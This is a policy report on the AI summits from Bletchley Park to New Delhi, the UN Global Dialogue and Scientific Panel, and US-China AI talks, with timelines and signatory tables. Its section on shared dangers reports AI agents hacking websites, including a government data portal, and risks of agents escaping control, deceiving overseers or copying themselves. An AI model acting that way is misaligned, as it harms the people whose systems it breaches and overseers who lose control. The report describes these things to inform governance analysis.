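# The AI summits and the UN dialogue on AI as venues for coordination between the United States and China

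## The AI race between the United States and China, and what an international order would have to do

The AI summits are a series of government meetings on artificial intelligence that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and moved on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The United Nations has its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 member states and first met in Geneva in July 2026. The United States and China also talk directly, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a US-China AI Dialogue, which the US government calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The two countries build most of the world's most capable AI systems and compete to build better ones. Governments and researchers disagree about whether such meetings can restrain that competition.

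### Frontier AI and the race to build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a legal file and help plan a laboratory experiment, whereas older programs each did one job. The frontier models of 2023 no longer qualify, so any rule for "frontier" models needs a test that is updated as the technology improves. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

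To train a model, a company adjusts billions of internal numbers using a huge body of data, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Access to chips therefore largely determines who can work at the frontier. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that reports to the Global Dialogue, estimated that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). However, a count by country may miss some of the computing power that Chinese developers use. *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, describes Chinese companies that trained models on advanced American chips in rented Southeast Asian data centres,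 a practice that Washington has moved to curb.

An AI race is competition in which each side develops AI faster than it otherwise would because it fears the other will get ahead. Two companies that hurry only to win customers are competing, but they are not racing in this sense. Nobody can observe how fast a country would have developed AI without a rival, so the best evidence of a race is the reasons leaders give for not slowing down.

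American officials have stated those reasons explicitly. In the late summer of 2026, President Trump asked American AI companies not to slow development, so that the country would keep its lead over China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the talks with Beijing, told a New York audience on 10 November that the two countries would have to reconcile "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

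The Chinese evidence is more mixed. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, opposed calls from the heads of the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI for a slower pace, arguing that development comes before everything else. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted scientific evidence and market conditions to set the pace. Neither argument, as reported in DonanımHaber's Turkish article *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, rests on fear of the United States. Both men are advisers and do not speak for the government, but their remarks leave open whether China is racing in the strict sense or simply developing as fast as it can. The motive is easier to see in military affairs. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA for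 its report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide and act faster than their adversaries.

### The dangers they share

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which raised concerns about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the control of AI systems. Three years later, the list of concerns is longer and some of them are no longer hypothetical. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an Agence France-Presse article in The Straits Times, includes the hacking of infrastructure, help with biological weapons and agents that escape control among the risks that concern both countries. It also names military use and mass surveillance as possible flashpoints.

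Loss of control occurs when an AI agent pursues a goal in ways its developers did not intend and cannot stop in time. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Scientific Panel found that agents' capacity to do software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Concern about this extends beyond the West. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said at the Hong Kong forum, which he moderated, that recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to design and train their successors, has already begun.

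People can direct an AI model to carry out cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws in software, and an AI agent may also do this without anyone's order. Attacks that nobody ordered are harder for diplomats to deal with. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the AFP report, asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He said it was unclear how either government could assure the other that the attack was not deliberate.

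The worry about biological weapons is that a model could guide someone without specialist training through steps that used to require it. An outbreak would spread across borders, and people in other countries can download a model once its developer has published it. A country's own safeguards therefore protect it only in part.

Military escalation could result from a misread accident of the kind LaRoche describes, or from haste. Liao worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments first define which decisions humans must make. He also concedes that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error would start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, governments will find it hard to negotiate limits.

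A race makes each of these dangers worse because the rival may catch up while a country spends time on testing and safeguards. Whether both countries would gain by slowing down together depends on what each expects to win by being first.

### Declarations, resolutions, pledges and binding agreements

Governments and companies have responded with documents that can look alike in a news report but differ a great deal in law.

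A summit declaration is a text that governments at a meeting agree on and publish together. It records their intentions but creates no legal obligation. A government that ignores its own declaration can expect only criticism and some loss of trust.

The UN's member states adopt General Assembly resolutions by vote or by consensus. Under the UN Charter, these resolutions can be binding on the UN's internal business, such as its budget, but are otherwise only recommendations. Resolution 79/325 set up the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel but placed no limit on what any country may build. A state breaks no law by disregarding an Assembly recommendation on AI. The Security Council can bind all UN members, but the United States and China each hold a veto there.

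A voluntary company pledge does not bind any state. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit, for example, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A company can later rewrite its framework. If it breaks its promise, customers and employees may object, but a regulator can intervene only where national law gives it grounds, such as a rule against deceiving consumers.

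A binding agreement, whatever its title, creates obligations under international law for the states that consent to it. If one party commits a serious breach, the others may suspend or end the agreement, and the state at fault owes reparation. But no world police force enforces such an agreement, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

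Some understandings are less formal than any of these. Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA pointed out that no written statement from their meeting includes the agreement.

### Five functions of an order that restrains a race

A binding treaty does not by itself restrain the states that join it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while it was a party. Because fear of the other side drives a race, an international order that restrains the race has to give each government good reason to believe that when it holds back, its rival is holding back too. That requires participation by both powers, a shared account of the risks, specific limits, verification, and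 consequences for violations.

Both countries need to take part mainly because of how much computing power they hold. On the Scientific Panel's figures, rules without the United States would leave out about three quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Rules without China would leave out a smaller share, but it belongs to the one competitor that Washington gives as its reason for speed. Attendance alone is not enough, because restraint depends on both powers accepting the same terms. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States attended the Global Dialogue at working level, with a senior adviser from the White House science office who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

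Without a shared account of the risks, each side can take the other's warnings for a tactic. This was part of Gong Ke's objection in Hong Kong. He did not want appeals from powerful people with interests at stake to decide the pace of development. A scientific body with members from many countries can reduce that suspicion. The Scientific Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose to make no policy recommendations because they feared these would politicise the evidence. This protects the panel's credibility and leaves governments to work out what they need to do given the evidence.

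Specific limits define what a party may not do in terms that an outsider could apply, such as a ceiling on the computing power used to train one model or a set of tests that a model must pass before release. "Human control" does not yet meet this standard. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the November understanding, it is unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. The agreed channel for AI incidents has a similar problem. Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP consulted, asked whether its text would define an "incident" and whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. Limits on AI also go out of date quickly. If the capacity of agents doubles every four to seven months, it grows roughly three- to eightfold in a year, about the time between the Paris and New Delhi summits.

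Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The parties might inspect sites, exchange data or watch from a distance, as states do with missiles. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with their understanding on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Consequences for breach could be sanctions, the loss of some benefit that the agreement provides, or the other side's release from its own promise. To deter a government, they have to be predictable and outweigh what it would gain by cheating.

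These functions depend on each other. Inspectors need a specific limit to check against, and penalties require a way to detect breaches. Performing all of these functions is difficult, but rival states have shown restraint without all of them at least once. In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through parallel public promises, with no treaty and no inspections. But the Cold War was ending and the fear behind that race was fading, while the United States and China are not in that position in 2026.

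This report assesses the summits, the UN bodies and the bilateral talks against the five functions. This test covers only a forum's power to restrain a race, and a forum can be useful without that power. For example, a direct line for AI incidents could keep an accident from turning into a military crisis without slowing AI development in either country.

Some governments also reject the aim itself. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he added that it has some bad elements and needs watching. His position is not wholly consistent, since Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* carries a report that he and Xi both want regulations. In China, Gao Wen rejected a general slowdown but accepted narrower restrictions on systems that could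 exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Many other governments have different priorities. In the written consultations before the Global Dialogue, most other groups put safety first, while governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack chips, skills and institutions. These governments may therefore consider a forum successful even if it restrains nobody.

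### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

The table lists the AI summits, the main UN steps and the US-China meetings relevant to AI. The last two entries are planned meetings. The Taiwanese newspaper report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) gave 27 November as the date of the next US-China AI Dialogue, and the Associated Press expected Trump and Xi to meet again in Miami in December.

| Date | Setting | Event |
|---|---|---|
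| 1–2 November 2023 | AI summits | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park |
| 15 November 2023 | US-China | Biden–Xi meeting, Woodside, California |
| 21 March 2024 | United Nations | General Assembly resolution 78/265 |
| 14 May 2024 | US-China | Intergovernmental talks on AI, Geneva |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI summits | AI Seoul Summit |
| 1 July 2024 | United Nations | General Assembly resolution 78/311 |
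| 22 September 2024 | United Nations | Global Digital Compact |
| 16 November 2024 | US-China | Biden–Xi meeting, Lima |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI summits | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| 26 August 2025 | United Nations | General Assembly resolution 79/325 |
| February 2026 | AI summits | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| 13–15 May 2026 | US-China | Trump's state visit to China |
| July 2026 | United Nations | Preliminary report of the Scientific Panel |
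| 6–7 July 2026 | United Nations | Global Dialogue, first session, Geneva |
| September 2026 | US-China | AI talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| 23–25 September 2026 | US-China | Xi's state visit to the United States |
| 19 November 2026 | US-China | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen |
| 27 November 2026 (announced) | US-China | US-China AI Dialogue, next session |
| December 2026 (expected) | US-China | Trump–Xi meeting at the G20 summit, Miami |

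## What the AI summits produced and which states signed

The AI summits have no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. The host government names the summit, decides whom to invite and leads the drafting of the main text, which the other participants then sign or decline. The United States and China have both signed the main text at only two of the four summits, Bletchley Park in 2023 and New Delhi in 2026. Neither text obliges them to do anything an outsider could check.

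### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government brought about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its decision to invite China had divided the governing Conservative Party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, asking him to reconsider. She argued that nobody could expect China to keep to what it agreed at the summit, because of its attitude to international law, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*, which quotes the letter. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) reports that she wanted Britain to work with its allies. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers, The Independent reported.

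China accepted, and Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, appeared on the same stage as the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) quotes both in favour of cooperation. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that the Chinese delegation also asked for developing countries to have more say in AI governance. That request had little effect on the Bletchley text, but later summits moved in that direction.

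On the first day of the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The full text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), contains the strongest description of danger that the United States and China have both signed at a summit. The signatories recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional.

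The operative wording is much weaker. Governments "resolve" to work together to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. They set themselves the tasks of building a shared scientific understanding of those risks and developing "respective risk-based policies", which may differ according to national circumstances and law. They "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but no government promises to require this. The summit was therefore no test of Truss's prediction, because the text is too vague for anyone to tell when a government has broken it.

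The more concrete work took place on the second day, when Sunak chaired a smaller meeting for what his government called like-minded countries. The EU and ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed a plan with AI companies for testing the next generation of models. Under the plan, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments accept a growing role in making sure that outside evaluators test frontier models developed in their countries. The tests should take place before and after release and cover capabilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society. Governments also plan to share the results, when they can do so safely, with other countries where a model will be used.

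This plan is also voluntary, but it goes further than the declaration by specifying who should be responsible for testing, when to test and what to test for. Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company was part of it.

The reason for China's absence from the plan is still unclear. The Independent had reported before the summit that Chinese officials would not be invited to the second day, and Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. Yet the Chinese science ministry said afterwards that Wu had attended the second day's ministerial meeting, although Britain had not listed China among the participants and Wu did not appear in the group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that the ministry declined to explain why China had not agreed to the testing proposal. China may have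 refused, or Britain may have drafted the plan for a group that was never meant to include it. The plan refers to working with governments that have "aligned interests", which fits the second explanation somewhat better.

The Bletchley summit had two other lasting results. Every country present, including China and the United States, welcomed a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, who is now a co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel. It became the International AI Safety Report. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own. These government bodies test advanced AI models and study their risks.

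Participants also raised ideas they were not ready to adopt. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, and that governments might treat some models as dangerous until their developers proved them safe. It also records a suggestion that governments test models early in training. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at the summits in South Korea and France.

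### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its organisers dropped "safety" from the title and added innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. Even so, this summit came closest to setting specific limits on frontier AI.

Leaders met by video on the first day and adopted the Seoul Declaration. The signatories were the same ten countries and the EU that had agreed to the testing plan at Bletchley Park. They called for closer cooperation on safety, innovation and inclusivity, and for interoperable national frameworks, meaning that countries' rules can work together without being identical. China did not take part in the leaders' session.

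Ministers met in person the next day, and 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The United States signed, but China, which sent representatives to the meeting, did not. The ministers agreed to work on thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and to prepare proposals before the Paris summit. Their examples included a model that could substantially help a non-state group acquire chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. An agreed threshold would have given governments a specific limit to write into their rules, but the leaders' statement in Paris contains none.

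#### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Companies set their own thresholds in the commitments that did emerge from Seoul. Sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit. Nine were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The only Chinese developer among the sixteen was Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops the GLM models. Four more developers joined later, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. The better-known Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

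Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. The terms work as a sequence:

1. The company assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. It defines thresholds at which the risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them, and explains how it chose them.
3. It describes the safeguards that will keep a model below those thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches them.
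4. If no safeguard can keep the risk below a threshold, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

The companies also promised to assign internal responsibility for meeting these commitments, to invest in better methods of assessment and to tell the public how they are carrying the commitments out. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justifies, but they promised to share more with trusted parties such as their home governments.

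Because of the fourth step, this is the only text in the series in which anyone promises to stop. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it, without needing anyone else's agreement. Two companies can therefore set very different thresholds and both comply. A later section examines whether the signatories kept their commitments.

The commitments are also the only specific safety text from the summits with both American and Chinese signatories, although Zhipu's signature did not bind the Chinese government and did little to reassure the American one. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology.

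#### The network of safety institutes

The governments that adopted the Seoul Declaration also agreed to link their safety institutes, so that their scientists could compare methods and run tests together. The network, which does not include China, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

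The network does practical work, such as a joint exercise in July 2025 on testing AI agents, which covered cybersecurity and whether agents leak sensitive information. If governments ever want to verify an agreement on AI, they will need shared testing methods like these. The United States can now develop them with its allies inside the network, while Chinese evaluators would have to learn about them from publications or through separate contacts.

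The names of these bodies have changed along with the politics. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. None of the four new names includes "safety", though the testing has continued.

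### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended. The summit's main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published it with a list of signatories that included 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories, possibly because other organisations added their names.

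China signed the Paris summit statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) immediately highlighted the two missing signatures, because Britain had started the summit series fifteen months earlier and the United States has most of the leading AI companies.

The statement sets six priorities: wider access to AI; openness, ethics and safety; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and international cooperation on governance. Its practical measures include a platform for AI in the public interest, an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on the labour market.

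The signatories devote one short paragraph to frontier risks, in which they praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and promise more work on transparency and on AI's threat to reliable information. They do not mention the threshold proposals that ministers promised in Seoul or take up the stricter measures that Bletchley participants agreed to revisit in France.

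The signatories of the Paris text, including China, reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel, which the General Assembly set up six months later. No other part of the text had a clear institutional follow-up.

Like the earlier summits, the statement covers only civil uses of AI, according to a note reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Governments discuss military AI at a separate series of conferences, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. So the summits have never dealt directly with military escalation, the danger that Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen.

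Britain and the United States, which did not sign, gave nearly opposite reasons. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. Vice President JD Vance, speaking in Paris three weeks after the Trump administration took office, warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also warned other governments against working on AI with "authoritarian regimes", which most listeners took to mean China. Washington had already cancelled plans for staff of its AI safety institute to attend.

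China, by contrast, sent a more senior official than the vice minister it had sent to Bletchley Park. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended and offered to work with other countries on development and security. Chinese institutions also used the summit to present the new China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. The association is a network of existing organisations, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a single government laboratory. It gives foreign institutes a contact in China, but it is less clear whether it can test a Chinese company's model before release or speak for the Chinese government.

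### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 21 February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country. Delegations from more than 100 countries attended, including over 20 heads of state or government. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, as did Britain.

Reports of the number of endorsers vary but can be reconciled. When the text came out on 21 February, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that India's technology ministry then announced the addition of Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which raised the total to 91. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists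 89 endorsers, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates from between the two announcements. The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, so the final total includes 89 countries, the number given in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Russia and Iran are among them, though neither had signed at Bletchley Park or in Paris.

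The declaration covers seven subjects: access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. On most of these, the endorsers "take note of" an initiative, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a playbook on training workers. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

Little about safety remains in the declaration. India had set up a working group on "safe and trusted" AI for the summit, but the corresponding section of the declaration is titled "Secure and Trusted AI". The endorsers observe that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. They recognise the value of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation, and they welcome a shared collection of tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. The words "safety", "risk"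 and "harm" do not appear in the declaration, whereas the signatories at Bletchley Park, including India, had written of catastrophic harm.

In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies also agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, so that researchers can study the effects on jobs and productivity, and to test their models better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Both promises could be useful, but neither concerns dangerous capabilities. In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hopes they will lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors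 with more urgency than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

American policy had not softened between Paris and New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech to the summit and encouraged other countries to build their own systems on American technology. Nolan reports that India also joined Pax Silica during the summit, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains that aims to counter China's AI efforts.

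The change in the text more likely explains the American signature. The Paris statement referred to market concentration, coordination in international governance and the new UN bodies. The New Delhi declaration contains none of these and includes a promise to respect national sovereignty. This is an inference, since Washington may also have wanted to please its host. The British signature is harder to reconcile with the reasons London gave in Paris, because the New Delhi text contains even less on governance and national security.

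### What each power signed

The table includes the companies' promises because they are the most specific texts in the series, although no government is a party to them.

| Summit | Text | United States | China | Specific obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | None |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Statement on safety testing | Joined | Did not join | Voluntary plan for outside testing before and after release |
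| Seoul, 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Signed | Did not sign | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed | Did not sign | Non-binding promise to prepare proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Seoul, 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Nine companies at the summit | Zhipu at the summit, two more companies later | Voluntary: publish a safety framework, set thresholds, stop if safeguards fail |
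| Paris, 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Companies only | Companies only | Voluntary: publish usage statistics, test in more languages |

Whenever governments set themselves a specific task on frontier risks, China either stayed out or was excluded. The United States and China signed the same text twice in four summits, and both times the text left them free to carry on as before. Their joint signatures are therefore weak evidence of how far either government would accept limits on its own developers.

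The table also does not establish that China was reluctant to sign. A group of American allies and partners drew up the testing plan and the Seoul Declaration, and China may never have had a real chance to shape either text. The ministerial statement is better evidence of reluctance, because India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and other countries outside that group signed it, while China, which attended the meeting, did not. Even then, China may have objected to the thresholds, or simply to joining a text that others had largely written.

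### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park has outlasted every policy proposal from that meeting. It is the summits' main contribution to a shared account of the risks. Bengio chairs it, independent experts write it, and an advisory panel that includes government nominees reviews it. The report summarises evidence without recommending policies.

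An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, to which 96 experts contributed, followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of the New Delhi summit. Because the field moves too fast for a yearly report, Bengio's team also published two shorter updates in late 2025, one on new capabilities and their risks and the other on technical safeguards.

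The first edition sorts the risks into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of control; and systemic effects, for example on jobs and the environment. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless or unnecessary measures if they act before there is clear evidence of a risk, but may be too late to protect anyone if they wait for it.

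The United States and China both backed the first edition of the report. China and other countries also backed the second, but the United States declined to. American scientists can still use the report's evidence, but American officials now have less reason to treat its findings as common ground in talks with Beijing.

### From safety to impact, and on to Geneva

Many observers say the summits' agenda began to shift from governance to commerce in Paris. Some policymakers told Nolan that New Delhi was a natural progression from the French summit and often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. The funding announcements support this view. At Bletchley Park, Britain and its partners presented an £80 million programme for AI in development. In Paris, President Emmanuel Macron announced almost €110 billion of private investment in French AI, and the EU presented a €200 billion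 investment initiative. In New Delhi, India's electronics minister spoke of more than $200 billion in AI and related technology over two years. These figures mix public and private money, much of it not yet spent, and are not strictly comparable, but they indicate that later hosts wanted the summits to attract investment.

Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 explains why the United States did not sign in Paris, but it explains only part of the change. The organisers in Seoul had already put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety while Joe Biden was president, and France had chosen the title "AI Action Summit" before the American election.

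The interests of the hosts probably mattered more. Britain has few frontier developers of its own but wanted a leading role in AI safety. France had Mistral, a promising developer, and feared that Europe would fall behind. That fear grew in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best. Macron used the Paris summit to call for simpler European rules. India wanted investment, and access to AI for countries that cannot build frontier models. For such hosts, a summit succeeds if it attracts companies and capital, which is harder to do with a meeting about restrictions.

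The growing number of participants also helped move the text away from frontier risks. A text for 89 countries has to satisfy governments that have no frontier developer to regulate and mainly want access to the technology. China had spoken up for developing countries at Bletchley Park, so a broader agenda suited its diplomacy. It also suited Washington once the text no longer touched on global governance. Both powers were content to leave frontier risks out, and most other participants were more interested in access, so nobody with enough influence insisted on keeping them in.

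Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", and several researchers agreed. An opposing view is that the early summits were too narrow and the later agenda corrected the imbalance. Even at Bletchley Park, many participants wanted governments to deal with present harms such as discrimination and disinformation as urgently as with frontier risks. But the organisers could have widened the agenda without dropping the work on thresholds, and the Paris and New Delhi texts contain no replacement for it.

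Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028. The Geneva meeting is so far titled "AI Summit", without "safety" or "impact" in the name.

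## What the United Nations has produced and how the two powers voted

Every member state has a seat and one vote in the UN General Assembly, whereas the host of an AI summit chooses the guests. Any delegation can request a recorded vote, which documents each country's position. In 2024 the United States and China co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI. By February 2026 they were voting on opposite sides, mainly because the American position had changed.

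### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States acted first, with a draft resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and its use for sustainable development. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/265 on 21 March 2024. According to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, the American representative who introduced it spoke of existential challenges and said governments must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us".

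In the resolution, the Assembly encourages governments to develop rules for AI, calls on them to protect personal data and monitor systems for risks, and resolves to narrow the gap between countries that have the technology and those that lack it. According to IISD's *UNGA steers use of safe, secure, trustworthy AI for sustainable development* (2024), it also calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. This is the closest either 2024 resolution comes to a prohibition, though each state decides for itself whether any of its systems fall into that category.

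The UN General Assembly then adopted China's draft as resolution 78/311 on 1 July 2024. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is mostly a list of ways to help developing countries. It calls for richer states to offer training, joint research laboratories and transfers of technology "on mutually agreed terms", which means every transfer needs the supplier's consent. It mentions risks only a few times, in passing. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General for a report on the difficulties that developing countries face.

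Each government supported the other's text. China was one of 123 co-sponsors of the American resolution, and the Chinese one had more than 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Bloomberg (2024) reported that the United States was one of the Chinese resolution's sponsors. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, meaning no delegation asked for one. A government can let a text pass this way without endorsing every line.

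Observers disagreed about how much the mutual support meant. The ABC News report described the two resolutions as first steps in cooperation between rivals, while Bloomberg called the Chinese text largely symbolic and part of a tug of war for supremacy in AI. Both readings fit the texts, which required neither government to give anything up. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, thanked the United States for its positive role and, at the same press conference, attacked a proposed American rule to restrict investment in Chinese AI and chips. He could cite the resolution's call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" against the rule, but the United States could co-sponsor that wording and keep its restrictions.

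Fu also said that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI. The resolution is more modest, with members supporting a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation but describing its role in AI capacity-building only as important. Beijing either did not ask for stronger wording or could not get the other sponsors to agree to it.

### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

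On 22 September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. In the compact, member states decided to create the UN's two permanent bodies on AI, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but left the details for later. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on those details, which began in New York in January 2025, and the Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

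It did so by consensus, seven months after Donald Trump returned to the White House. American diplomats let the AI resolution pass without a vote. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, they did call a vote that day on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against.

#### What the two bodies may do

The Scientific Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The panel has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

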